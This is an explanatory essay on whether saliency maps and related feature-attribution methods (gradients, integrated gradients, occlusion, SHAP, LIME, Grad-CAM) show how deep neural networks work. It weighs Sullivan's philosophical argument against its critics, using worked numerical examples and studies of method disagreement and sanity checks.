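# Whether Saliency Maps Show How a Deep Neural Network Works

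## The question and the argument behind it

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many layers and many adjustable weights, which are set by training on examples. These networks recognise objects in photographs, read X-rays and forecast the weather, often very accurately, yet the people who build them usually cannot say how a particular network reaches its answers. Saliency maps are among the tools they use to find out. A saliency map assigns a number to each part of one input, such as each pixel of a photograph, and software usually draws the numbers as a heatmap over the picture. A high number is meant to mark a part that mattered a great deal to the network's output.

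Philosophers disagree about how much scientists learn from saliency maps. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (British Journal for the Philosophy of Science, 2022), Emily Sullivan argued that maps and similar indirect tools give scientists enough knowledge of a trained network's high-level workings to use the network to understand the world. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that the maps give scientists far less knowledge than this, and that scientists' poor grasp of their networks limits what they can understand with them. The disagreement is relevant to much current research. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) cite work from neuroscience, physics, biochemistry, economics, medicine and several other fields in which researchers explain a model's outputs in the hope of learning about what it models.

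### How an image classifier works

Reading handwritten digits is a standard exercise for networks. The input is a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, which the computer holds as 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The output is ten numbers, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and the digit with the highest number is the network's answer. Between the two lie the hidden layers, each of them a row of nodes. A node takes the values from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function:

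a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming values, the w's are the weights, b is the bias and σ is the non-linear activation function. The result, a, becomes an input to the next layer. Even a small network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 nodes and 10 outputs has 784 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 79,400 weights. A network with hundreds of layers can have hundreds of millions.

The modeller chooses the number of layers, the number of nodes in each, the activation function and the form of the input data. Training then sets the weights, which usually start out random. The network processes a picture whose correct label the modeller has supplied, and backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. Stochastic gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The best-known digit collection has 60,000 labelled pictures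 for training, and the network goes through them many times. Many modellers also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of nodes in each round to keep the network from fitting the peculiarities of the training pictures.

After training, the modeller runs the network on a test set, in this case 10,000 pictures not used in training, and counts the correct answers. A good score is a reason to expect the network to do well on other pictures of the same sort. This expectation rests on the assumption that a model that fits a large enough set of training examples will also fit new examples. Sullivan, following common usage, calls this assumption the inductive learning hypothesis.

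Training a network to read digits does not require anyone to decide what makes a 7 a 7. A programmer who wrote a digit reader by hand would produce rules about strokes and loops that a colleague could read, whereas training produces 79,400 numbers. Anyone with access to the network can print these numbers, and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accordingly describes networks as "structurally transparent" even though their inner workings escape understanding. But the numbers come without any explanation of what they mean. According to *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026), the structure of a trained network is at best very hard to interpret, and at worst some of its weights mean nothing at all. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists the interpretation of networks with billions of weights among the unsolved problems. Joel Dudley, who helped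 to build "deep patient", a network that predicts disease from medical records, said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

### Levels of ignorance

Sullivan thinks Dudley's remark fails to distinguish between very different amounts of ignorance. She calls part of a model an implementation black box when the modeller knows what task it performs but not how. *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (2022), a reply to two critics, uses a program that draws a subway map to illustrate how such boxes nest. The program's task is to draw the map. One of its sub-steps works out which stations connect, and that sub-step has sub-steps of its own. A person can know the task at one level and be ignorant of everything beneath it. Each sub-step has its own task, but it is also part of the implementation of the step above it.

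The lowest-level black boxes in a neural network are not a problem. A modeller can call the activation function with a one-word command without needing to see the code behind it. The weights are more opaque, because the modeller cannot predict which parts of the data will matter most or interpret why training produced certain weights for them. Dropout makes this worse, because the modeller does not know which nodes are active in a given training round.

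At the highest level of black box, a person knows only which outputs go with which inputs. Sullivan grants that explanation and understanding look very limited in this case, but says this depends on background knowledge. For example, a sealed box that computes factorials does not limit the understanding of someone who already knows what a factorial is.

### The argument in premises

Sullivan sets out her case in prose. Reconstructed as numbered steps, it runs as follows.

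1. Ignorance of how a network works blocks understanding of the world with that network only when the ignorance is total, that is, when the modeller knows nothing but inputs and outputs.
2. Modellers know how they trained and validated the network, which gives them a general idea of how the finished network works.
3. Saliency maps and similar tests show whether the network uses features that are relevant to its task.
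4. Modellers therefore know enough about the network's high-level workings, and their ignorance is not total.
5. What remains to limit their understanding of the world is therefore link uncertainty.

Link uncertainty is Sullivan's term for a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is about. One of her cases is a network that sorts photographs of moles into malignant and harmless. Dermatologists have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance bears on whether it is cancerous, so link uncertainty is low. A network with the same hidden weights, applied to a subject where no such evidence exists, would give its users much less understanding. On this view, better understanding usually comes from work outside the network, in clinical trials, long-term studies or further statistical models, and examining the network's internal workings adds little. The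 view is still under discussion, and *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) restates it as an analogy between machine learning models and the deliberately simple "toy" models of other sciences.

The argument depends heavily on the word "only" in its opening premise. Sullivan gives good reasons to think that total ignorance prevents understanding and that some partial ignorance is harmless. It does not follow that all partial ignorance is harmless, and she does not quite say that it is. She allows that implementation matters for some questions, and in her reply to her critics, Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, she adds that she had not offered a roadmap of which levels a scientist needs to know. Her paper *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* goes further, arguing that where a mistaken conclusion would do more harm, the modeller needs more transparency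 inside the model as well as better evidence outside it. How much modellers need to know therefore depends on the case, and the argument needs some account of what they do know that could be enough.

Knowledge of the training procedure alone cannot show which features a network relies on. Suppose two teams train networks of the same design, by the same method, on two collections of mole photographs. One network comes to rely on the outline of the mole, and the other on something in the background that happens to accompany malignant moles in its collection. Both teams would describe the same training procedure, and if the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, both could report the same score. Sullivan writes that once training is over, a modeller can check whether the network has picked up the relevant features "only through indirect means", and her example is the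 saliency map. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about maps.

She also concedes that saliency maps are general approximations, "not detailed assessments", and that they leave several low-level and mid-level dependencies hidden. She claims they are nonetheless "enough to satisfy our need to know the high level details". In support, she points out that a map can expose a network that relies on a proxy, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data without being what makes it right, such as snow in pictures of wolves. This is a reason to think maps can be used to rule out a bad network, but it doesn't settle whether they can certify a good one, and they would need to do something closer to that to be "enough".

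Sullivan became, if anything, more confident in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (2022), which holds that the available interpretability techniques supply the necessary details about how a model reached its decision. *SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) examines feature attribution, the family of methods that score input features for one prediction, which includes saliency maps. It concentrates on the two leading methods: LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction, and SHAP, which uses game theory to divide a prediction among the features. Sullivan found a serious risk that the distortions these methods introduce are not as harmless as those in the ideal gas law. Her evidence includes a test in which the best method only approached 85 per cent agreement with the network. That figure does not apply directly to saliency maps, since a heatmap makes no predictions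 to compare with the network's. But it would be odd to accept the 2024 finding about these related methods and remain fully confident in the 2022 claim about saliency maps.

### What "high-level functioning" can mean

Much of the dispute depends on what "high-level functioning" means. The phrase covers anything a network does that we can describe without referring to individual weights. This includes at least three things: which features the network relies on, what rule it computes from them, and why it succeeds on new data.

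Knowing which features a network relies on is not enough to work out the rule it uses to combine them. For example, a network that relies on two features of a mole, an irregular border and uneven colour, might answer "malignant" whenever either is present, or only when both are. These two rules use the same features but give different answers for every mole with only one of them. A real network combines far more features, in ways that may change from one kind of picture to another, so a full list of its features would still be consistent with a vast number of rules.

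Knowing the network's rule also doesn't explain why the network succeeds. Someone who could write down the whole function from pixels to answers would still want to know why a function fitted to one collection of pictures also gets others right. The toy digit network has more weights than there are training pictures, so it could in principle come close to memorising its examples and then fail on everything else. Trained networks so often avoid this failure because of their training, data and architecture together. A research project at the University of Bern, *Improving Interpretability. Philosophy of Science Perspectives on Machine Learning*, also treats as separate questions what networks learn, why they are so successful, and where their success ends.

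Sullivan's argument mostly requires knowing which features a network uses. Her passage on saliency maps concerns whether a network has picked up relevant features or proxies, and the chapter on values says that what matters for understanding is the "higher-level abstract features" a model relies on, together with the outside evidence for them. She does not require knowledge of the full rule, and she treats testing and statistical theory as grounds for expecting good performance on new data.

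Räz and Beisbart mostly deny the other two. They argue that nobody knows the function a network computes the way people know the factorial function, whose short description yields the output for any input. They also argue that researchers have no satisfactory theory of why networks do well on new data, so a network's predictive success is for now a brute fact. They also have doubts about maps as guides to features, chiefly because each map concerns a single input, but their main argument does not depend on those doubts.

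Both sides could therefore be right about much of this. Saliency maps might correctly show that the mole network relies on borders and colour, which is what Sullivan wants, while the network's rule and the reasons for its success remain as obscure as Räz and Beisbart say. Sullivan's argument is weaker where she relies on analogies with factorials and with Thomas Schelling's simple model of segregated neighbourhoods, because in both cases everyone knows the rule and only its implementation is hidden. For the analogies to support her conclusion about networks, she needs either to know the network's rule as well or to explain why knowing the features can substitute for knowing the rule.

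### Kinds of understanding

Whether features are enough also depends on what one wants to understand, and how well. Understanding of a model is knowing how it works, while understanding with a model is using it to understand something in the world. A dermatologist who can say which pixels drive the mole network's answers has some understanding of it. If the network helps her see why certain moles are dangerous, she has understanding with it. Sullivan argues that understanding with a model requires only a modest understanding of it, and the dispute is over how much counts as modest.

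Explanatory understanding is understanding why something is the case. In *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025), Beisbart lists conditions for it, drawn from several philosophers, and tries to stay neutral between their theories. A person must have an explanation, which Beisbart takes to be an argument that concludes with a statement of the thing explained. The argument must contain no irrelevant information and must meet some further condition, such as containing a law of nature or describing a cause. The explanation must be correct, at least in central respects. The person must also accept it, be justified in accepting it, and be able to work with it, for instance by inferring what would have happened if the facts had been slightly different. A forecaster who correctly predicts a thunderstorm but can say nothing about why it formed does not meet these conditions.

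Objectual understanding is a grasp of a subject and of the connections within it. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, on whom Beisbart draws, allows several kinds of connection, including logical and merely statistical ones. For example, someone who knows that two symptoms of a disease tend to occur together, and that both are more common in old age, has a little objectual understanding of the disease even if they can't explain anything about it. Grasping explanations adds to objectual understanding, but a person can have some without grasping any.

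A related distinction is between how-possibly explanations, which describe something that could produce a phenomenon, and how-actually explanations, which describe what does produce it. Sullivan holds that networks offer how-possibly explanations until researchers have reduced link uncertainty, after which the networks can help answer why-questions about the actual world. She ties understanding closely to explanation but says that her arguments do not depend on any particular theory of either. Her thesis therefore has a weaker and a stronger reading. The weaker one, that a partly understood network can reveal correlations or suggest a possible cause, is fairly easy to believe. The claim that a network can show why something happens requires more of the network and more knowledge of it among its users.

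### From a map to a claim about the world

Claims about networks also differ in scope. A local claim is about one input or inputs very close to it, for example, that the pixels along the left edge of the mole mattered most in this photograph. A global claim is about the network's behaviour over many inputs, for example, that the network relies on the borders of moles. Sullivan herself classes saliency maps as methods that approximate what mattered "locally around each prediction", and distinguishes them from methods that try to capture a network's behaviour as a whole. But knowledge of a network's high-level workings is global, so the argument needs something more than a saliency map to reach its conclusion.

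Oh and Jin describe a chain with two links. The first, from the explanation to the model, holds when the explanation is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model relied on, whether or not that looks sensible to people. The second, from the model to the phenomenon, holds for prediction when the model's outputs reliably match what happens. For saliency maps, the first link contains several inferences that can fail separately. The following steps lead from a heatmap to a conclusion about skin cancer, with the mole network as the example.

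1. From the numbers to the trained network. The bright pixels along the edge of the mole reflect what the network learned in training, and are not just a by-product of the picture or of the method that drew the map.
2. From one picture to the network's behaviour in general. What holds for this photograph holds for the many others the network will classify, including ones for which nobody has drawn a map.
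3. From highlighted regions to features. The network responds to the irregular outline in that region, and not to the colour or texture of the same pixels, or to a proxy that happens to lie there.
4. From features to an explanation. Reliance on the outline accounts for the network's answers, which requires some idea of how the network combines the outline with everything else it uses.
5. From the network to the world. Irregular outlines have a real connection with malignancy, and a person who learns that the network uses them is in a better position to understand why some moles are dangerous.

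## How a saliency map is computed and what its numbers mean

Readers can draw conclusions about a network from a saliency map only if they know what its numbers measure, and different methods measure different things. When the mole network rates a photograph as malignant, a pixel might matter because changing it slightly would change the network's score, because it accounts for a share of the score, or because covering it would lower the score. A pixel that matters in one of these ways may not matter in the others.

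Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the current definitions in a survey of 105 works. They concentrate on attribution methods whose scores should add up to a known total:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

Here f is the network's output for one class, such as "malignant", x is the input, and φᵢ is the score of feature i. The baseline x′ is a reference input, such as a black image, that represents the absence of information. Several popular methods do not satisfy this equation. Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between methods to five choices: what counts as removing a feature, which baseline to use, which path to follow from the baseline to the input, which altered inputs to try, and which rule to use for passing the output back through the layers. They conclude that every method makes assumptions.

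A function of two inputs is enough to show most of the differences:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + 0.1·x₂

ReLU (rectified linear unit), a very common activation function, returns its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The inputs x₁ and x₂ can represent the brightness of two pixels, so the baseline (0, 0) is a black picture. The output rises with x₁ until x₁ reaches 1 and then stays flat as x₁ increases further, while x₂ always adds a tenth of its value. The output is 0 at the baseline and 1.1 at (2, 1).

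### The gradient and saturation

Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman made saliency maps for image networks in 2013 from the plain gradient:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient with respect to feature i is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays the same. Backpropagation already computes such rates for the weights during training. Continuing the calculation back to the input gives a rate for every pixel in a single pass, so the method needs very little computation.

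At (2, 1) the gradient is (0, 0.1). Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 1.1 to 0.1, while setting x₂ to 0 lowers it only to 1.0. Someone who reads the gradient as importance will wrongly conclude that the network relies on x₂ alone.

The slope at (2, 1) is zero because the function is saturated. The first input has already moved the function onto its flat part, where slightly raising or lowering that input doesn't change the output. Similarly, a mole's border might be so irregular that making it slightly smoother wouldn't change the network's score for "malignant". The gradient correctly measures sensitivity to small changes, but that sensitivity is a poor guide to what produced the output.

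Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used the one-variable version of this function to criticise the plain gradient. The problem also occurs without ReLU's sharp corner. Sarpong and Commey give the smooth function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1.

A simple modification multiplies each derivative by the value of the input:

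φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the slope by the input comes from linear models, where each coefficient times its input is exactly that input's contribution to the total. For a network, the product is the contribution the feature would have made if the slope had been the same all the way from zero. In the example, the products are (0 × 2, 0.1 × 1) = (0, 0.1), which add up to 0.1 and leave 1.0 of the output unaccounted for.

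### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed measuring the gradient along the whole way from the baseline to the input. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line between the two, averages the slope along the line, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ] dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the line passes through the points (2α, α). The slope for x₁ is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so it averages ½. Multiplying this average by the change in x₁, which is 2, gives a score of 1. The slope for x₂ is 0.1 everywhere and x₂ changes by 1, so its score is 0.1. The two scores add up to 1.1, the difference between the function's value at the input and its value at the baseline. This property, called completeness,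 holds for any differentiable function and follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the right value, and they advise users to check the total. The check is useful even in this example, where 20 steps give x₁ a value of 0.9 instead of 1.

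The scores depend on the baseline as well as the network. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the whole line lies in the flat part of the function, and integrated gradients give (0, 0.1), the same as the plain gradient. The results for both baselines are correct, because they divide up different increases in the output, 1.1 over its value for a black picture and 0.1 over its value for a picture whose first pixel is already fairly bright.

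In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) found the same effect in a network trained on simulated data. One input, which averaged 2, added its own value to the outcome. It was an important feature when its contribution was measured from zero, but its typical contribution was close to nothing when measured from the average input.

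For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black baseline, because a black image shows no objects and the network's score for it is near zero. Sarpong and Commey think a zero baseline is "almost always wrong for image inputs" and prefer a blurred or average picture. Any pixel that equals the baseline has xᵢ − xᵢ′ = 0, so it gets a score of zero regardless of how the network uses it. Moles are dark, so a black baseline reduces the scores of the pixels a dermatologist would want to know about. Other baselines have the same problem with different pixels. An average picture, for example, gives a score of zero to any pixel of average brightness.

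Mathematical arguments for integrated gradients do not settle the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats two interchangeable features alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They give four sets of conditions that do single the method out within a class of methods, but these conditions take the baseline as given.

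One of the original conditions, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same scores, however differently their layers produce that output. The plain gradient and integrated gradients both meet it. The condition is reasonable for scores that describe the function from pixels to answers, but it matters for Sullivan's argument because these scores cannot distinguish one implementation from another. A complete record of a network's inputs and outputs would determine every score. The map summarises the network's behaviour around one picture in a way that a glance at the outputs could not, but it does not show how the layers produce that behaviour.

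### Removing parts of the input

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus took a more direct approach in 2014. Occlusion covers part of the picture and records how far the output falls:

φₚ = f(x) − f(x with patch p replaced)

In the example, replacing one input at a time with 0 gives (1.0, 0.1). *Salience Maps* (Bau 2024), a teaching text, describes the original experiment, in which a small grey square moved across each photograph. Covering most places had little effect, but the score for "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. Bau also notes that a single picture takes hundreds of runs of the network, and that the grey square is arbitrary, since one could use a circle or blur the region instead. A network may also respond strangely to a grey square because it never saw one in training, and the drop in the score is then poor evidence of how much the covered part matters.

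Removing one part at a time can mislead when the effect of one part depends on another. In the earlier mole example, one rule labels a mole "malignant" if it has either an irregular border or uneven colour, and the other rule requires both. Suppose a mole has both features, and the output is 1 for "malignant" and 0 otherwise. Under the "either" rule, removing one feature changes nothing because the other is enough, so occlusion gives both features a score of 0. Under the "both" rule, removing either feature lowers the output to 0, so each gets a score of 1 and the scores add up to twice the output.

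SHAP avoids this by removing features in every possible combination. It uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a group's earnings among its members:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. Here |S| is the number of features in S, n is the total number of features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The formula is equivalent to adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the output rises when feature i is added. In the running example the order makes no difference, and the result is again (1, 0.1).

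For the mole with both features, each feature has a Shapley value of ½ under the "either" rule and also under the "both" rule. The scores are complete and fair in the game theorists' sense, but a reader cannot tell from them which rule produced them. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, saying their work does not address interactions between features or "the logic employed by the network".

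Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is infeasible for thousands of pixels. Software therefore samples combinations and often works with superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels treated as one feature. Users must also define v(S) by choosing whether a missing feature takes its baseline value, a value drawn from other pictures, or a value that fits with the features still present. These options can produce very different scores when features are correlated.

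LIME also switches features on and off, but fits a simple linear model g to the results:

minimise Σ_z π(z) · [ f(x_z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

Each z is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features stay, and x_z is the input altered accordingly. The weight π(z) is larger for versions closer to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated models. The coefficients of g are the scores. Without the penalty, LIME gives (1, 0.1) in the running example, because the output for the four combinations of present and absent features happens to be exactly linear. KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, is the same procedure with a particular choice of weights and no penalty.

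### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, one of the most popular methods for images, does not start from pixels at all. A convolutional network, the standard design for much image work, slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, which is a grid of numbers giving the strength of one learned pattern at each place. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps Aₖ of one layer, usually the last convolutional one, and calculates a weight for each:

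cₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Z is the number of places in the grid, so cₖ is the average sensitivity of the output to pattern k. The method then adds up the weighted feature maps and discards negative totals:

Grad-CAM(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ cₖ · Aₖ(i, j) )

The running example has no feature maps, so suppose instead that one pattern appears at the top left with strength 3 and weight 0.5, and another appears at the bottom right with strength 2 and weight −0.2. Multiplying strength by weight gives totals of 1.5 at the top left and −0.4 at the bottom right. The finished map keeps the 1.5 but replaces the −0.4 with 0, so it doesn't show that the bottom right counted against the class.

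The result roughly measures where patterns that favour the class are present, but its values are not shares of the output. Bau remarks that the averaging step has no simple theoretical justification beyond working well in practice. Averaging can also lose information. If a pattern raises the output in the top half of the picture and lowers it equally in the bottom half, its average weight is zero and it disappears from the map. A later variant, HiResCAM, drops the averaging for reasons like this.

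Grad-CAM maps look smooth largely because they are computed on a coarse grid. A common network design reduces a 224-by-224-pixel picture to a 7-by-7 grid, which the software then stretches to cover the picture. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) notes that this can spread similar values over large areas. A soft glow around the edge of a mole may therefore come from the stretching, so it does not show that the network responds to a soft-edged region.

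### From scores to a heatmap

After a method produces its scores, they are converted into colours for display. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report whether they kept the signs of the scores or took absolute values, and whether they rescaled, clipped, smoothed, thresholded or recoloured them. Each of these steps can change what a viewer concludes.

An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows why the signs of the scores matter. They applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and coloured positive scores green and negative scores red. The lesions had positive scores at their edges and negative scores inside, so they inferred that the network focuses on the boundary. If they had displayed absolute values, the edges and interiors would both have been bright, and a viewer would have concluded that the network responds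 to the whole lesion. For pictures of everyday objects, they instead multiplied the original photograph by the scores, so a dark part of the photograph stays dark even if its score is high.

The colour scale can hide large differences. Many programs stretch each map so that its highest score has the brightest colour. The plain gradient (0, 0.1) then shows x₂ at full brightness, as bright as a score of 1 in another map. If the program instead clips every score above 0.1, to keep a few extreme pixels from dominating, the integrated gradients (1, 0.1) appear as two equally bright pixels, even though one score is ten times the other.

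Smoothing can change how features rank. SmoothGrad, a widely used remedy for speckled maps, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. In the running example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 rarely moves x₁ off the flat part of the function, so x₁ scores about 0.02. With a standard deviation of 1, it scores about 0.16. The score of x₂ is 0.1 in both cases, so the noise level determines which input looks more important.

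Each map is also computed for one output. The mole network has a score for "malignant" and a score for "harmless", and each score has its own map. The network's reported probability depends on both scores, so a map of the probability can differ from both of those maps. *CASE* (2025) compared the maps for a network's two highest-ranked answers. For VGG, an older and fairly simple image network, the two maps overlapped by more than half with most methods. A bright region on the "malignant" map is weak evidence that the region counts toward malignancy if the "harmless" map would highlight much of it too.

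### Why methods disagree

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP, all approximate the network with a linear function near the input. The methods can disagree because they differ in which nearby inputs they use and in how they measure the error of the approximation. Grad-CAM does not fit this scheme.

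In the running example, the linear function 1 + 0.1·x₂ matches the network exactly wherever x₁ is at least 1, but is wrong by 1 where x₁ is 0. Han and colleagues proved that, unless the network is itself linear, an approximation that works well in one neighbourhood works badly in at least one other, so no method can be best in every neighbourhood.

Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of its inputs, to show that two complete methods can differ even when they use the same baseline. The table adds the other methods for comparison.

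| Method | Running example at (2, 1) | min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0, 0.1) | (1, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0.1) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0) |
| Occlusion | (1, 0.1) | (1, 1) |
| Shapley value | (1, 0.1) | (½, ½) |

All the baselines here are (0, 0). On the straight path to (1, 3), x₁ is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. The Shapley value splits the credit because neither input raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, still call a preference between these two results "somewhat subjective".

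Methods also often disagree in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They also compared six methods on several kinds of data, mainly by rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the features in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. For a network that predicts risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for multiple defendants. For a network that classifies news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

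Their results for images depended heavily on the size of the features. They explained the answers of ResNet-18, a standard image network, for 1,449 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole superpixels, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. The 0.90 is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the superpixels came from ready-made outlines of the objects in the photographs. Two methods that rank only a few such regions have far less room to differ than two that rank thousands of pixels.

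Koenen and Wright argue that most disagreement arises because the methods measure effects differently, not because some explanations are worse than others. The results from the tables of defendants and loan applicants support this: the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with integrated gradients, while methods from different pairs disagreed. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) found the same division in models that relate brain scans to behaviour. Integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated at 0.96 or higher, but the plain gradient's correlations with them were close to zero or negative, including one of −0.35.

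This cannot be the whole explanation, because for single pixels Krishna and colleagues also found strong disagreement between the other pairs of gradient methods, including pairs that had agreed on tabular data. Noise is probably part of the reason. Sarpong and Commey describe how gradients in deep networks can fluctuate almost randomly from one input to the next, and a ranking of thousands of nearly random numbers will not match any other ranking. This kind of disagreement does count against the maps, at least for single pixels.

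The choice of method can also reverse a comparison between networks. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest X-rays and measured how much each network's maps changed between an early and a late stage of training. They used only pictures that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, and scored the overlap between the early and late highlighted regions, where 1 means identical. With LayerCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, the network InceptionV3 had the most stable maps, at 0.78 against 0.70 for DenseNet201. With another variant, Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 had the most stable maps, at 0.69 against 0.64. The second gap is small compared with the variation between pictures, but a hospital that tried only one variant would not have seen that the ranking can depend on the variant.

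Sarpong and Commey propose that researchers check that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and baseline, and handle missing features the same way before treating a disagreement as evidence about the network. Researchers should then estimate how much of the difference comes from sampling error. They need to decide which method to believe only if a disagreement remains after these checks. Agreement needs similar caution, since two closely related methods can agree and both miss what the network relied on.

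Sullivan's premise that saliency maps show whether a network uses relevant features does not specify a method, and her argument works only if the method suits that purpose. For example, a network might use snow as a proxy for wolves. If a picture contains a lot of snow, the network may be saturated, meaning that slightly more or less snow would not change its answer. The plain gradient could then be near zero over the snow and miss the proxy, while occluding the whole snowy area would probably reveal it.

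Practitioners seldom choose on such grounds. When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons they gave for choosing one concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published. Another 32 per cent of the reasons were that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better. One of the main reasons to draw a saliency map is to discover when a network relies on something unexpected, and a person who picks the map that looks right will rarely do so.

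## Whether a map depends on what the network has learned

Räz and Beisbart give two reasons to doubt that saliency maps reveal much about how a network works in general. The first is that each map concerns a single input, and the second is that a map may be unreliable even for that input. If so, a general conclusion drawn from thousands of maps would be no more reliable than the maps themselves. For their main evidence, they cite a study of whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some popular methods produce much the same map whether or not the network has learned anything. If a map from one of these methods highlights the border of a mole, that is no evidence that the network learned to use the border.

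### Random weights and shuffled labels

Everything a network learns in training is in its weights, so replacing the weights with random numbers should change any map that depends on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the cascading version, they randomised the layer nearest the output, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input, comparing the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others as trained.

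They randomised Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object, in 17 stages. They also trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected network on the handwritten digits and on Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. On the digits, the convolutional network classified 99.2 per cent of the test pictures correctly and the fully connected network 98.7 per cent.

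In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a picture of a 7 might have the label 2, and trained networks until they gave the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of the training set. A network can only do this by memorising, and on new pictures these networks did no better than guessing. If a method produces the same map for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map cannot explain how the pictures relate to their correct labels.

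They compared pairs of maps using four measures. Two are rank correlations, one on the signed scores and one on their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the two maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. Unrelated maps score close to 0 on all four.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially as the randomisation went on. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation, known for its crisp and attractive maps, computes the plain gradient but also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back from the output. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to add fine detail. Adebayo and colleagues reported that neither method's maps changed on any network, however much of it they randomised. They also tried guided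 backpropagation on a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones, and its maps for the trained network were virtually indistinguishable from its maps for one with completely random weights.

Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the shape of a bird after several stages of randomisation, and they remained similar to the original maps on measures that ignore signs. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The shape survives because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have the value 0, so they score 0 whatever the gradient is. Even a random gradient therefore gives a speckled map in the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied pictures by random numbers and confirmed that the picture dominates the result.

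Shuffling the labels gave similar results. The maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a person who saw only such a map could easily mistake it for a sensible explanation.

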